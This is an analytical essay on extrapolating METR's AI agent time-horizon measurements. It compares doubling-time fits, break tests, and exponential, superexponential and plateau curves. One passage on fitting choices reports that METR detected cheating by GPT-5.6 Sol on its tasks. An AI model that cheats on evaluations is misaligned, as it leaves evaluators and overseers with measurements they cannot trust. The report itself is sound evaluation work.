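In METR's January note, Kwa estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of passing all of 300 independent tasks, so it would often pass every task in a much smaller set. TH1.1 has only 228 tasks across all lengths. The tasks also have to be diverse and realistic, or the set could miss the kind of task that an agent fails in actual use.

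Measuring a 99% horizon would require a set of tasks in which far fewer than 1% are broken or wrongly scored. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, a perfect agent would score 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every model would be zero. People might not do much better by this standard. Barry cites research suggesting that they fail 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks.

Forecasting a date for 99% success therefore requires assuming a curve for how success rates fall as tasks get longer. If task length doubles every seven months, the 99% milestone comes about three and a half years after the 50% one under the half-life rule, and almost six years after it under a Weibull curve with k at 0.6.

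## Fitting a trend and testing whether progress has sped up

The straight line that METR fits to the logarithms of the horizons has this equation:

log₂(H) = α + β · d

H is a model's 50% time horizon, and d is its release date, meaning the day its developer announced it. α sets the height of the line, and β is its slope. Each increase of 1 in log₂(H) is a doubling of H, so β is the number of doublings per month (or per day) and the doubling time is 1/β. Kwa and colleagues fitted the line by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points.

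Four of the horizons Lee lists are enough to show the calculation. GPT-5's horizon is longer here than the 2 hours 17 minutes METR first reported because the task suite has since changed.

| Model | Release date | Months since March 2023 | Horizon | log₂ of minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0 | 4 min | 2.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 21 | 40 min | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 29 | 3 h | 7.5 |
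| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 35 | 12 h | 9.5 |

The least-squares slope is 0.207 doublings per month, so the doubling time is 4.8 months. Without GPT-4, the slope rises to 0.296 and the doubling time falls to 3.4 months. Leaving out one old model makes progress look over 40% faster.

### Which models to include

METR usually fits its line to models that set a record when they came out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has done the same in its own analyses. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also tries three alternatives. One uses all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. Another uses the best score available on each day. The third also uses daily values but draws a straight line between consecutive records, so that a burst of releases doesn't look like faster progress.

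Using only record-setting models puts the fitted line slightly above the true frontier. A model whose horizon METR overestimates is more likely to count as a record, and it can then keep out a better model whose horizon METR underestimates. This wouldn't affect the slope if the errors stayed the same size over the years, but the newest horizons have the widest confidence intervals, so recent growth probably looks a little too fast. Gaps in the data also affect the trend, because METR lacks the capacity to test every model and skips some releases.

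A forecaster could also use weighted least squares, which gives uncertain horizons less weight, but Kwa and colleagues found that this made little difference to the trend. Weighting doesn't help with a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, whose estimated horizon depends on how METR scores its cheating. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with its standard scaffold. A forecaster's best option with such a model is to fit the trend several times, once with each estimate and once without the model.

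### Which years to include

The starting year matters more than any of these choices. The table shows METR's doubling times for the 50% horizon. The two from the 2025 paper use TH1, and the next three are from METR's January 2026 update.

| Models in the fit | Task suite | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | TH1 | 207 days |
| 2024 only | TH1 | 143 days |
| Since 2019 | TH1.1, with TH1 for models before 2023 | 196.5 days |
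| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 130.8 days |
| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 88.6 days |
| Latest trend, as reported in November 2026 | TH2 | about 3.6 months (110 days) |

The last figure, from Faisal, is second-hand. It would be a slowdown compared with the trend since 2024 but a speed-up compared with the trend since 2023, so we can't tell from it whether progress changed pace in 2026 until we know which models it covers.

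Comparing rows from different suites is risky too. The two windows that start in 2024 have doubling times of 143 and 89 days, but the second includes newer models and different tasks. METR says the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. It also warns against comparing growth on TH1 and TH1.1 over the whole period, because it didn't re-estimate the horizons of models from before 2023.

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time much less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a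 factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same.

An error that grows or shrinks with task length changes the slope of the trend line. Kwa and colleagues found a likely example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to open-source software, and got a doubling time of around 70 days. The benchmark's task lengths are estimates, and they seem to be too short for the easiest tasks. This makes the weaker models' horizons too short and so exaggerates the growth since then. ErnestScribbler describes a possible error in METR's own data. If stronger programmers did the harder tasks, METR's times for those tasks would be too short. The newest horizons would then also be too short, and true growth would be faster than the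 chart shows. METR hasn't published the data needed to check this.

### The slope is more certain than the next model

Kwa and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the long-run doubling time runs from 166 to 240 days. Over one year, the horizon would grow 2.9-fold at the slow end of that range and 4.6-fold at the fast end, a difference of only a factor of 1.6. The measured horizon of a single new model can easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, so a forecaster could have the trend exactly right and still miss the next model's horizon by a wide margin.

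Over longer periods, the slope matters more. After five years, the two ends of the same interval differ by 3.4 doublings, a factor of more than ten, while the measurement error for one model would still be about a factor of two.

A short window has the opposite weakness, because one noisy estimate can change the slope a lot. In the four-model example, moving Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from the bottom of its confidence interval (5 hours) to the top (66 hours) shortens the doubling time from 5.5 to 3.9 months. Without GPT-4, the same move shortens the doubling time from 4.7 to 2.2 months. Kwa and colleagues said in 2025 that they had little confidence in their 2024–2025 trend, because only seven frontier models fell in that period.

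They also tested how much their projected date for a one-month horizon depended on the choice of tasks, runs and models, on errors in the human completion times, and on several analysis settings. The 80% confidence interval was about two years wide and centred on mid-2029, but it covered only errors in measuring the past trend. Most of their uncertainty was about whether the trend would change and whether it would carry over to real work.

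### Projecting to one month of work

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Reaching 167 hours, a working month, requires a 13.9-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings (log₂(13.9) = 3.8). The table gives the date this would happen at four doubling times. It also gives the time horizon each implies for September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The table then repeats the working-month forecast starting from a 40-hour horizon in September 2026.

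| Doubling time | One month, starting from Opus 4.6 | Implied horizon in September 2026 | One month, starting from 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | 62 hours | March 2027 |
| 110 days | March 2027 | 45 hours | April 2027 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | 36 hours | May 2027 |
| 207 days | April 2028 | 24 hours | November 2027 |

GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of one work week (40 hours) fits a doubling time of 110 or 131 days better than the other two doubling times. This is weak evidence because Opus 4.6's horizon, the starting point, is so uncertain. If it was 20 hours, the horizon doubled once in seven months, which matches the old long-run pace. If it was 5 hours, the horizon doubled three times in the same period. The two models' horizons also come from different task suites.

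Even so, the newer starting point narrows the gap between the fastest and slowest projections from 15 months to eight, because only about two doublings remain.

Starting from a record-setting model also tends to give an earlier date than starting from the fitted line. The line through the four models above is at about 8 hours in February 2026, while Opus 4.6 is at 12 hours, so starting from Opus 4.6 brings the forecast date for one-month tasks forward by nearly three months.

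Forecasters have to decide how much weight to give the faster recent trend. The forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes one forecast made in early 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. The forecaster raised this to 24 hours to allow for a possible speed-up, and put the 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours. The work-week horizon that Faisal reports is at the top of that range.

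### Testing for a break in the trend

To test whether progress sped up, a forecaster can compare the straight line with one that bends at a date τ:

log₂(H) = α + β · d + γ · max(0, d − τ)

The slope is β before τ and β + γ afterwards. A bent line always fits the data at least as well as a straight one, since it becomes straight when γ is zero. A better fit alone is therefore not enough to show a break. The Bayesian information criterion adds a penalty for each extra parameter, so the bent line scores better only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty. An out-of-sample test instead compares how well each line predicts models left out of the fit.

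Choosing the break date after looking at the data makes the evidence seem stronger than it is. Suppose the true trend is straight, and a test for a break at one date chosen in advance gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of giving at least one false alarm. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

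The same problem applies to single models. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was above the long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006, so a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 170 cases. But if they had picked o3 because it was the most unusual of their 12 frontier models, the chance of finding a gap that large would be about 7%. They did have another reason to test o3, which was among the newest models, where a recent speed-up would show first.

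Models released after a break in the trend was first suggested provide a fairer test of it. Kwa and colleagues suggested that the trend might have sped up from 2024 in their first paper, which METR published in March 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of just under an hour, and Opus 4.6 came out a little less than a year later. A 207-day doubling time predicts a horizon of about 3 hours for Opus 4.6, and the faster 143-day doubling time predicts about 5 hours. METR measured 12 hours, with an interval whose lower end is 5 hours. This is one noisy measurement, and METR changed task suites between the two models, but the result supports a speed-up.

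The speed-up probably did not come from the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where horizons grow easily. In Lee's figures, progress from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 minutes was mostly inside that stretch and still took 6.3 months per doubling. Progress from o1 to Opus 4.6 was entirely outside it and took 3.4 months per doubling. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, progress in ability sped up more than growth in horizons did.

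The evidence from 80% horizons is less clear. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. One commenter thought the 80% horizons had instead grown little after GPT-4, risen rapidly up to o3, and then returned to the earlier pace at a higher level. Another pointed out that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was almost exactly on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2, although its 50% horizon had seemed extraordinary. According to the comments, some METR staff also suspected that noise had raised the recent 50% estimates. These comments are a reason to doubt that growth sped up again after o3, but they don't show that it slowed, because METR's fitting procedure can make recent 80% horizons too short.

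### Epoch AI's test on four measures

Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures of ability. One was the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Another was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which statistically combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The other two were indexes that Epoch AI built, one from several mathematics tests and one from WeirdML V2, a set of programming problems in which models have five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

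For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, including a single straight line, a line with one possible bend and several curves that steepen continuously. Another, the "reasoning split", uses one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and a second for all other models. The two lines can differ in height and slope.

Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted later models. For METR's horizons, it fitted each curve to data up to January 2024 and used it to predict the horizons of later models. It then added the remaining models one at a time, refitting and predicting again after each. The main score was the average error on models released within six months of the last model used in the fit. Epoch AI also removed data points one at a time, or in blocks for the daily series, to see whether the best curve changed.

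Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up. Across those three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models performed best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. The conclusion held with all four ways of selecting the data. Several curves that steepen continuously also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

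The test doesn't give an exact date for the break. Epoch AI links the speed-up to the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, but notes that developers made several changes within a few months, including more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) and more computing power for each answer. The out-of-sample test guards against a curve that fits noise, but it doesn't remove all hindsight, because Epoch AI chose its list of curves in 2026, when the apparent speed-up was already well known.

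WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers haven't trained their models for WeirdML's restricted conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a break. The three measures that did show a speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training, so they are not three independent signs that AI as a whole is improving faster.

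### How far the other measures agree

*METR Time Horizons* reports that progress on the ECI also became roughly twice as fast in early 2024. METR's figures show a similar change, from threefold to tenfold growth a year, which about doubles the slope on a logarithmic scale. The agreement is useful because the ECI doesn't depend on how long METR's tasks take people.

There is less evidence of a second speed-up since then. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). That is about 17% faster, but the two estimates cover different periods and use different versions of the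 index, so the difference may not reflect a real speed-up.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection. To say that AI is accelerating, we need a scale on which each unit means the same improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. No measure of AI ability has this property. Steady exponential growth in horizons looks like acceleration on a linear scale and like constant progress on a logarithmic one. The objection matters less for forecasts of the horizon itself than for claims that a steeper line proves AI capability is growing faster, because the date when the horizon reaches 167 hours doesn't depend on the chart's scale.

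Forecasts of more distant milestones depend on whether the recent models represent a single jump or a lasting change in pace. thezvi considers this question for Anthropic's models in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates that these models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. A single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no change in pace before or after it, could explain the results for the public models alone, but not once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

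A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 7.4 doublings from Opus 4.6's horizon. If horizons jumped and then went back to doubling every seven months, they would reach that length in mid-2030. If they keep doubling every three and a half months, they would reach it in spring 2028. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would start slowing in 2026 and return to the seven-month pace in 2027. The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November shows no sign of a slowdown, but if it was fitted to two or three years of data, a slowdown in the last few months would barely affect it.

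## Choosing between exponential, superexponential and levelling-off curves

The formulas below give the 50% time horizon H at t months after a starting date, when the horizon is H₀. With a constant doubling time of D months, growth is exponential:

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/D)

One way to describe superexponential growth is to let the first doubling take D months and each later one take d times as long as the one before, with d below 1. The number of months that the first n doublings take is then:

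T(n) = D · (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

As n grows, dⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings take a total of D/(1 − d) months. The horizon reaches infinity after that time, which makes the growth hyperbolic. Other superexponential curves stay finite at every date. One example adds a squared term to the straight-line trend, log₂(H) = α + βt + γt², so that each doubling takes less time than the last.

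The usual saturating curve is the logistic:

H(t) = K / (1 + e^(−s(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, s sets the speed, and m is the month when the horizon reaches half the ceiling. Long before m, the curve is almost exactly exponential, with a doubling time of 0.69/s. Month m is the inflection point, after which the horizon gains fewer minutes each month than the month before.

The next table shows how many months a given number of doublings takes if the first one takes four months.

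| d | 3 doublings | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exponential) | 12 | 20 | 40 | never |
| 0.92 | 11 | 17 | 28 | 50 |
| 0.85 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 27 |

Ten doublings multiply the horizon by about 1,000, enough to take it from two hours to a working year. That takes 40 months at d = 1 but only 21 months at d = 0.85, where the horizon becomes infinite about five months later. Over the first three doublings, the two curves are less than two months apart, which is well within the error of a single horizon estimate.

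### What a close fit can show

In METR's original study, an exponential fitted the data from 12 frontier models better than a linear trend or a hyperbola, with an R² of at least 0.96. The researchers didn't fit curves with more parameters, such as a double exponential, because with so few models these would probably have fitted the noise. A double exponential includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it can never fit the same data worse.

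An R² of 0.96 is weaker evidence for a constant doubling time than it looks. Suppose progress had sped up steadily, from one doubling every nine months to one every three. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced, error-free points on that curve would still have an R² of 0.98. When horizons grow several thousandfold, a straight line fits almost any rising trend with a high R².

The poor fit of the hyperbola doesn't rule out much either. In its simplest form, H = A/(T − t), the horizon doubles whenever the time left until date T halves. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before (d = 0.5), a much sharper acceleration than with the table's values of 0.85 or 0.92. A post on the forum LessWrong later claimed that a hyperbola with a singularity in the near future fits METR's horizons better than an exponential does. Another user rechecked the calculation, found what looked like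 a serious error, and concluded that the exponential fits better.

### Four curves, one set of results

Moss's reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes for how ability grows over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power of time that can bend either way, and an S-curve with a ceiling. In this model, ability corresponds to the logarithm of task length, so a straight line means exponential growth in the horizon. Moss scored each shape on how well it predicted results left out of the fit, and the four scores were nearly the same.

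The curves give very different dates. The table shows the average forecast for two 50% horizons, with 95% credible intervals. The AI Futures Project uses horizons as long as 125 years to forecast when AI will automate coding.

| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential) | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
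| Power of time | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic give dates 10 months apart for when agents will complete one-month tasks, and 31 months apart for 125-year tasks. The uncertainty intervals on these dates are too narrow, as Moss acknowledges, because the model treats the times humans need for the tasks as exact.

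The dates in the first column are hard to compare with METR's because Moss seems to count a month as about 730 hours, around the clock, while METR counts 167 working hours. At Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, a horizon of just under five hours in November 2025 (METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5) would reach 167 hours in September 2027 and 730 hours in mid-2028. The straight line's date of September 2028 is closer to the 730-hour date.

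Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The Bayesian analysis started from a prior, a range of plausible values chosen in advance, and adjusted it to fit the data. The range for that date hardly moved, so METR's results contain almost no information about when, or whether, a singularity would come. With the power curve, the data did favour an upward bend over a downward one.

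A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of these shapes would fit the early models badly. He guessed that a straight line and a power curve with a slight upward bend would fit the whole period best. Moss refitted the curves with the older models included and again found almost no difference between the scores. All four smooth curves fit poorly around 2024, where the trend has a kink.

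Fitting a curve with individual results left out tests how well it fills gaps among models already measured, but not how well it predicts a model released a year later. Epoch AI did test predictions of later models and found a speed-up, but couldn't tell whether the trend had steepened once or was steepening continuously.

### The case for levelling off

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the 50% horizons of 15 frontier models, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, so on this fit growth was already slowing when they wrote. They present this as a plausible alternative and accept that exponential growth may continue. The version for the machine learning conference ICML has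 a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

The logistic curve fitted these 15 horizons better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, or a typical error of about 5 minutes against 18. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because they minimized the error in minutes while METR minimized the error in the logarithm of the horizon.

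When errors are measured in minutes, the longest horizons determine almost the whole fit. METR measured horizons of 92 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 137 minutes for GPT-5 that August. A logistic curve's inflection point is at half its ceiling, so a curve that passes close to both measurements, with its inflection point in June, has a ceiling of roughly three to four and a half hours. If the ceiling is 200 minutes and the curve passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, it gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 11 seconds, while METR measured about four minutes. This error is small in minutes, but it is a factor of about 20, or more than four doublings.

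Later models soon exceeded this ceiling:

- Claude Opus 4.5, released the same month as the last model in the fit, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its confidence interval started at 1 hour 49 minutes, so it was compatible with the curve.
- Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, had a horizon of 12 hours. METR measured it on the newer TH1.1 suite, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by about 30%, but raising the ceiling by the same proportion only brings it to about six hours.
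- GPT-5.6 Sol, released a few months later, had a horizon of 11.3 hours on the lowest of METR's three estimates.
- GPT-6 Astra's horizon, as Faisal reports, is about a work week.

The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is five hours, so that model alone would not refute the curve. The four models together do refute it, unless METR's methods have been inflating horizons severalfold. METR's long-run trend also predicted too short a horizon for Opus 4.6, so growth was faster than either curve implied.

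Ge and colleagues' second model splits a model's horizon into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here b is the base model's ability, which comes from its size, data and ordinary training, and r, which applies only to reasoning models, is the ability added by training them to reason in writing. Both b and r follow S-curves over time. In this account, base models improved exponentially until the cost of scaling them became prohibitive, and reasoning then kept the overall trend going. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. Growth would then level off unless there were another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

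A series of S-curves can look like one exponential for as long as new ones keep starting, so anyone who extends the exponential is assuming that they will. Ge and colleagues leave open whether another breakthrough is likely, since a curve fitted to past horizons can't show that.

They also prove that when S-curves start one after another and multiply together, their product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each S-curve flattens, and finally plateaus. On a logarithmic chart, this product can only bend downward, because the growth each S-curve contributes keeps shrinking. The theorem therefore doesn't account for the upward bend in METR's trend around 2024, though the fitted model can reproduce it by switching on the reasoning component when reasoning models appear.

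Ge and colleagues also tried exponential curves in place of the S-curves for b and r. The typical error rose from 14 minutes to 54, which they take as a sign that S-curves are more plausible. But METR's single exponential had a typical error of only 18 minutes on the same data, and the two-part exponential becomes a single one when γ₂ is close to zero. The two-part exponential could therefore have fitted at least as well as METR's curve, so its larger error must come from the fitting method. Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to success rates on individual tasks and only afterwards calculated the error in minutes.

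The two-part model gives almost the same forecasts as METR's trend until July 2026. That trend, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and doubling every 207 days, would have reached about five hours by then. Both components of the model would have passed their inflection points, so each could at most double again, which would keep the horizon below about 20 hours. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is about twice that, although on a new task suite. A new breakthrough in 2026 could also explain the gap, but the model can't be tested unless someone specifies in advance what counts as a breakthrough.

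These results are evidence against two particular ceilings, but they don't show that horizons can grow forever. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* grants that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. Its classic case is an epidemic, in which infections grow exponentially until most people have caught the disease, then slow down. The size of the population limits the total number of cases and is known before growth slows, but nobody has a comparable number for time horizons. A forecaster who expects a plateau needs a reason beyond the early part of the curve for putting it at 100 hours instead of 10,000.

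### How much weight a superexponential fit deserves

Hilton, who works on AI safety at the research organisation ARC, argues that it is unreasonable to give a superexponential fit to METR's horizons more than about 5% weight. He objects to measuring how quickly the trend has been getting steeper and extending that into the future. He still thinks growth will probably become superexponential eventually, once AI systems speed up AI research, and he accepts that growth in the near future could be faster than in the recent past.

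His main reason is that the cause of the recent speed-up should be temporary. The newest models in METR's original data were reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, for which developers had previously used little computing power. That amount can grow very fast from a low starting point, but once it is comparable to the amount used for older training methods, it can't grow faster than that amount does. The trend should then return to something like its earlier pace. Another new technique could cause another burst, but we can't tell from the shape of one burst how often they come. The five-year trend is a better guide to their frequency, since it may include earlier bursts.

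Hilton added that a measure influenced by so many factors will speed up and slow down for reasons that don't last. He also thought a straight line fitted the points reasonably well by eye, which made an extra parameter hard to justify. He did not think AI was yet contributing enough to research to bend the curve.

One of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project replied that he mostly agreed about the data. He gave the historical points slightly more weight as evidence for superexponential growth, but thought they barely distinguished it from exponential growth. His group had included a superexponential option mainly for conceptual reasons, and its original forecast weighted that option and the exponential one equally. The two sides mainly disagreed about one of those reasons, the claim that very long projects require few skills that shorter ones don't. Both therefore treat superexponential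 growth as an assumption that needs a separate argument, because METR's chart doesn't establish it.

Instead of a superexponential fit, Hilton also suggested extending the exponential trend of the last year to forecast one year ahead, and the trend of the last five years to forecast five years ahead. In Lee's list, the horizon rose from 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, a doubling time of 3.7 months. Applying the one-year rule by extending that pace for 13 months gives 35 hours for September 2026. The long-run doubling time of 207 days gives 11 hours. A superexponential curve whose first doubling takes 3.7 months, and whose later doublings each take 10% less time than the one before, gives 52 hours.

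GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about 40 hours is closest to Hilton's rule, but 52 hours is well within the measurement error. The result counts against extending the long-run average over a single year, but it leaves open the choice between a fast exponential and a mild superexponential. More models at the top of the chart may not settle this soon, because their horizons are the most sensitive to choices in METR's analysis.

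In 2026 Hilton described some possible evidence against his own position. Horizons in mathematics seemed to have grown faster than exponentially. He quotes the AI researcher Noam Brown, who lists four kinds of problems that models mastered about a year apart:

- grade-school problems, which take a mathematician about five seconds
- harder benchmark problems, which take about a minute
- problems from a qualifying exam for the US olympiad team, which take about 10 minutes
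- International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which take about 100 minutes

Each step is roughly tenfold, which is ordinary exponential growth with a doubling time of 3.6 months. It implied that models would manage problems of about 15 hours in 2026. Brown had expected a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous problem with a million-dollar prize, in 2028 at the earliest, but by his account it came much sooner.

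Hilton says that strong evidence for this break in the trend would count substantially against his argument, but that nobody has studied it carefully. People announce the open problems that AI solves and rarely mention the ones it fails on, so the successes may be unusually easy for AI. The estimates of human time also depend heavily on which mathematicians make them. One commenter pointed out that Epoch AI's mathematics index shows no clear speed-up over the same period, apart from a possible jump with GPT-6 Astra. Hilton replied that the index could rise steadily even while the time humans would need for the problems grew superexponentially, which is possible because the two measures use different scales.

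### Exponential in human time, not necessarily in ability

Suppose a model's ability rises by one point a month, and each doubling of task length requires another four points. The horizon then doubles every four months, which is exponential growth. Suppose instead that the first doubling requires four points and each later one requires 8% fewer than the one before. The same steady rise in ability then doubles the horizon ten times in about 28 months and makes it infinite after 50. The two curves differ only because they assume different relationships between ability and task length, and Nguyen and Fithian showed how little is known about that relationship for tasks longer than about 30 hours.

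The share of tasks in METR's suite that frontier models complete has risen in a roughly straight line, which has been steeper since 2024. Because the suite has roughly equal numbers of tasks in each doubling of task length, a rise of about six percentage points in that share corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon. Steady growth in the share of tasks completed therefore appears as exponential growth when the horizon is plotted in hours.

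Treating hours as a direct measure of ability leads to odd conclusions. On the newer suite, METR estimates a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. By that measure, one version update added more ability than all AI research up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the update accounts for 1.3 of the roughly 14 doublings since GPT-2, which seems closer to how people who used both models would describe it.

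The exponential trend may partly reflect how long people take, since a slightly harder task often takes them several times as long. Psychologists who time people on test questions usually find that differences in ability and difficulty multiply the time taken instead of adding a fixed amount. If each step up in difficulty doubles the time people need, a model that gains one step every few months will have an exponentially growing horizon. When the horizon doubles every four months, the human working time doubles, but the model's ability doesn't necessarily double.

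How the task suite was built could also bend the curve. If a long task is a chain of short steps, as in Ord's half-life rule, a small gain in reliability at each step greatly improves a model's chance of completing the whole task. Models that improved at a constant rate would then appear to speed up as they moved from TH1's shortest tasks to its longer ones. This may explain some of the early bend, but it doesn't explain the speed-up since late 2024 well. The first version of GPT-4, released in March 2023, already completed 98% of the short tasks, so nearly all measured progress since then has been on the longer ones.

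## Arguments that growth must become superexponential

METR's measurements barely distinguish a steady exponential from a gently accelerating one, so the case for superexponential growth rests mainly on reasoning about what a very long time horizon would mean. The main argument has three premises:

1. Developers will eventually build an AI system that outperforms people at coding tasks of every length.
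2. Such a system has no finite time horizon, because no task is so long that a person would be the better choice.
3. The system will arrive at a finite date.

An exponential curve is finite at every date, so it never reaches such a system. If the premises are true, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate coding and then AI research, uses this argument to conclude that the trend "should eventually shoot to infinity". Kwa also calls it a good argument in his January note for METR.

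The argument doesn't rule out a plateau. Someone who expects progress to level off before AI outperforms people on tasks of every length rejects the first premise, but most of the dispute is about the second.

### Does outperforming people make the horizon infinite?

People also fail more often at longer tasks. The success curve for METR's human baseliners crosses 50% at 98 minutes and falls to 22% at 16 hours. An AI system that matched them at every length would have a 50% time horizon of 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's. For the horizon to be infinite, a system has to be so much better than people that its success rate never falls below 50%, however long the task.

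In METR's equation, the horizon becomes infinite only if b is zero, meaning that long tasks are no harder than short ones. In Ord's half-life rule, the risk of failure per minute would have to be zero, so even a tiny constant risk of an unrecoverable mistake would keep the horizon finite.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that an infinite horizon is still likely. As tasks get longer, a vastly superhuman system's success rate could rise, level off above the required threshold, or keep falling until it drops below the threshold. He considers the last possibility much less likely than the other two, but not negligible. He illustrates his reasoning with human coders sped up 100 times, who can make 100 attempts in the time an ordinary coder makes one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, at least one attempt will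 succeed 87% of the time.

This calculation requires the attempts to be independent and the coders to recognise a correct result. Both are doubtful for very long projects. Nguyen and Fithian found that AI models, at least, tend to repeat their successes and failures on a given task. If a coder fails for the same reason every time, 100 attempts are little more likely to produce a success than one.

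A very long but finite horizon would weaken the argument considerably, because exponential growth can reach it. Going from 12 hours to 125 working years takes just over 14 doublings, or less than five years at four months per doubling.

### Comparing AI with human success rates

The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% bar with the success rate of METR's human baseliners. A model's human-relative horizon is the task length at which its success curve crosses the human curve. The model is more reliable than people on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones. If a and b are the model's values in METR's equation and a_h and b_h are the values for people, the curves cross at:

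t = 2^((a − a_h)/(b − b_h))

For GPT-5, the crossing point is about 4.5 hours, almost twice its 50% time horizon. As b approaches b_h, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point goes to infinity. A model can therefore have an infinite horizon even if its success rate falls with task length, as long as that rate starts higher than people's and falls no faster. This makes the infinite-horizon argument much more convincing for the human-relative measure than for METR's.

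It also makes the measure extremely unstable. Claude Opus 4.5 has a b of 0.40, compared with 0.38 for people and 0.58 for GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Its human-relative horizon is 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max's is 440 minutes. If Claude's b were 0.42 and its 50% horizon stayed the same, its human-relative horizon would fall to roughly 8 million minutes, or 16 years. On the fitted curves, both Claude and people would complete only about one in 200,000 tasks that are 444 billion minutes long, so it hardly matters which is ahead at that length.

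The result depends just as much on the people in the comparison. METR warns that its baseliners had weak incentives to finish long tasks. If better-motivated people could complete 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Claude's human-relative horizon would be 35.9 minutes, slightly below the 39.4 minutes for GPT-5.1 Codex Max.

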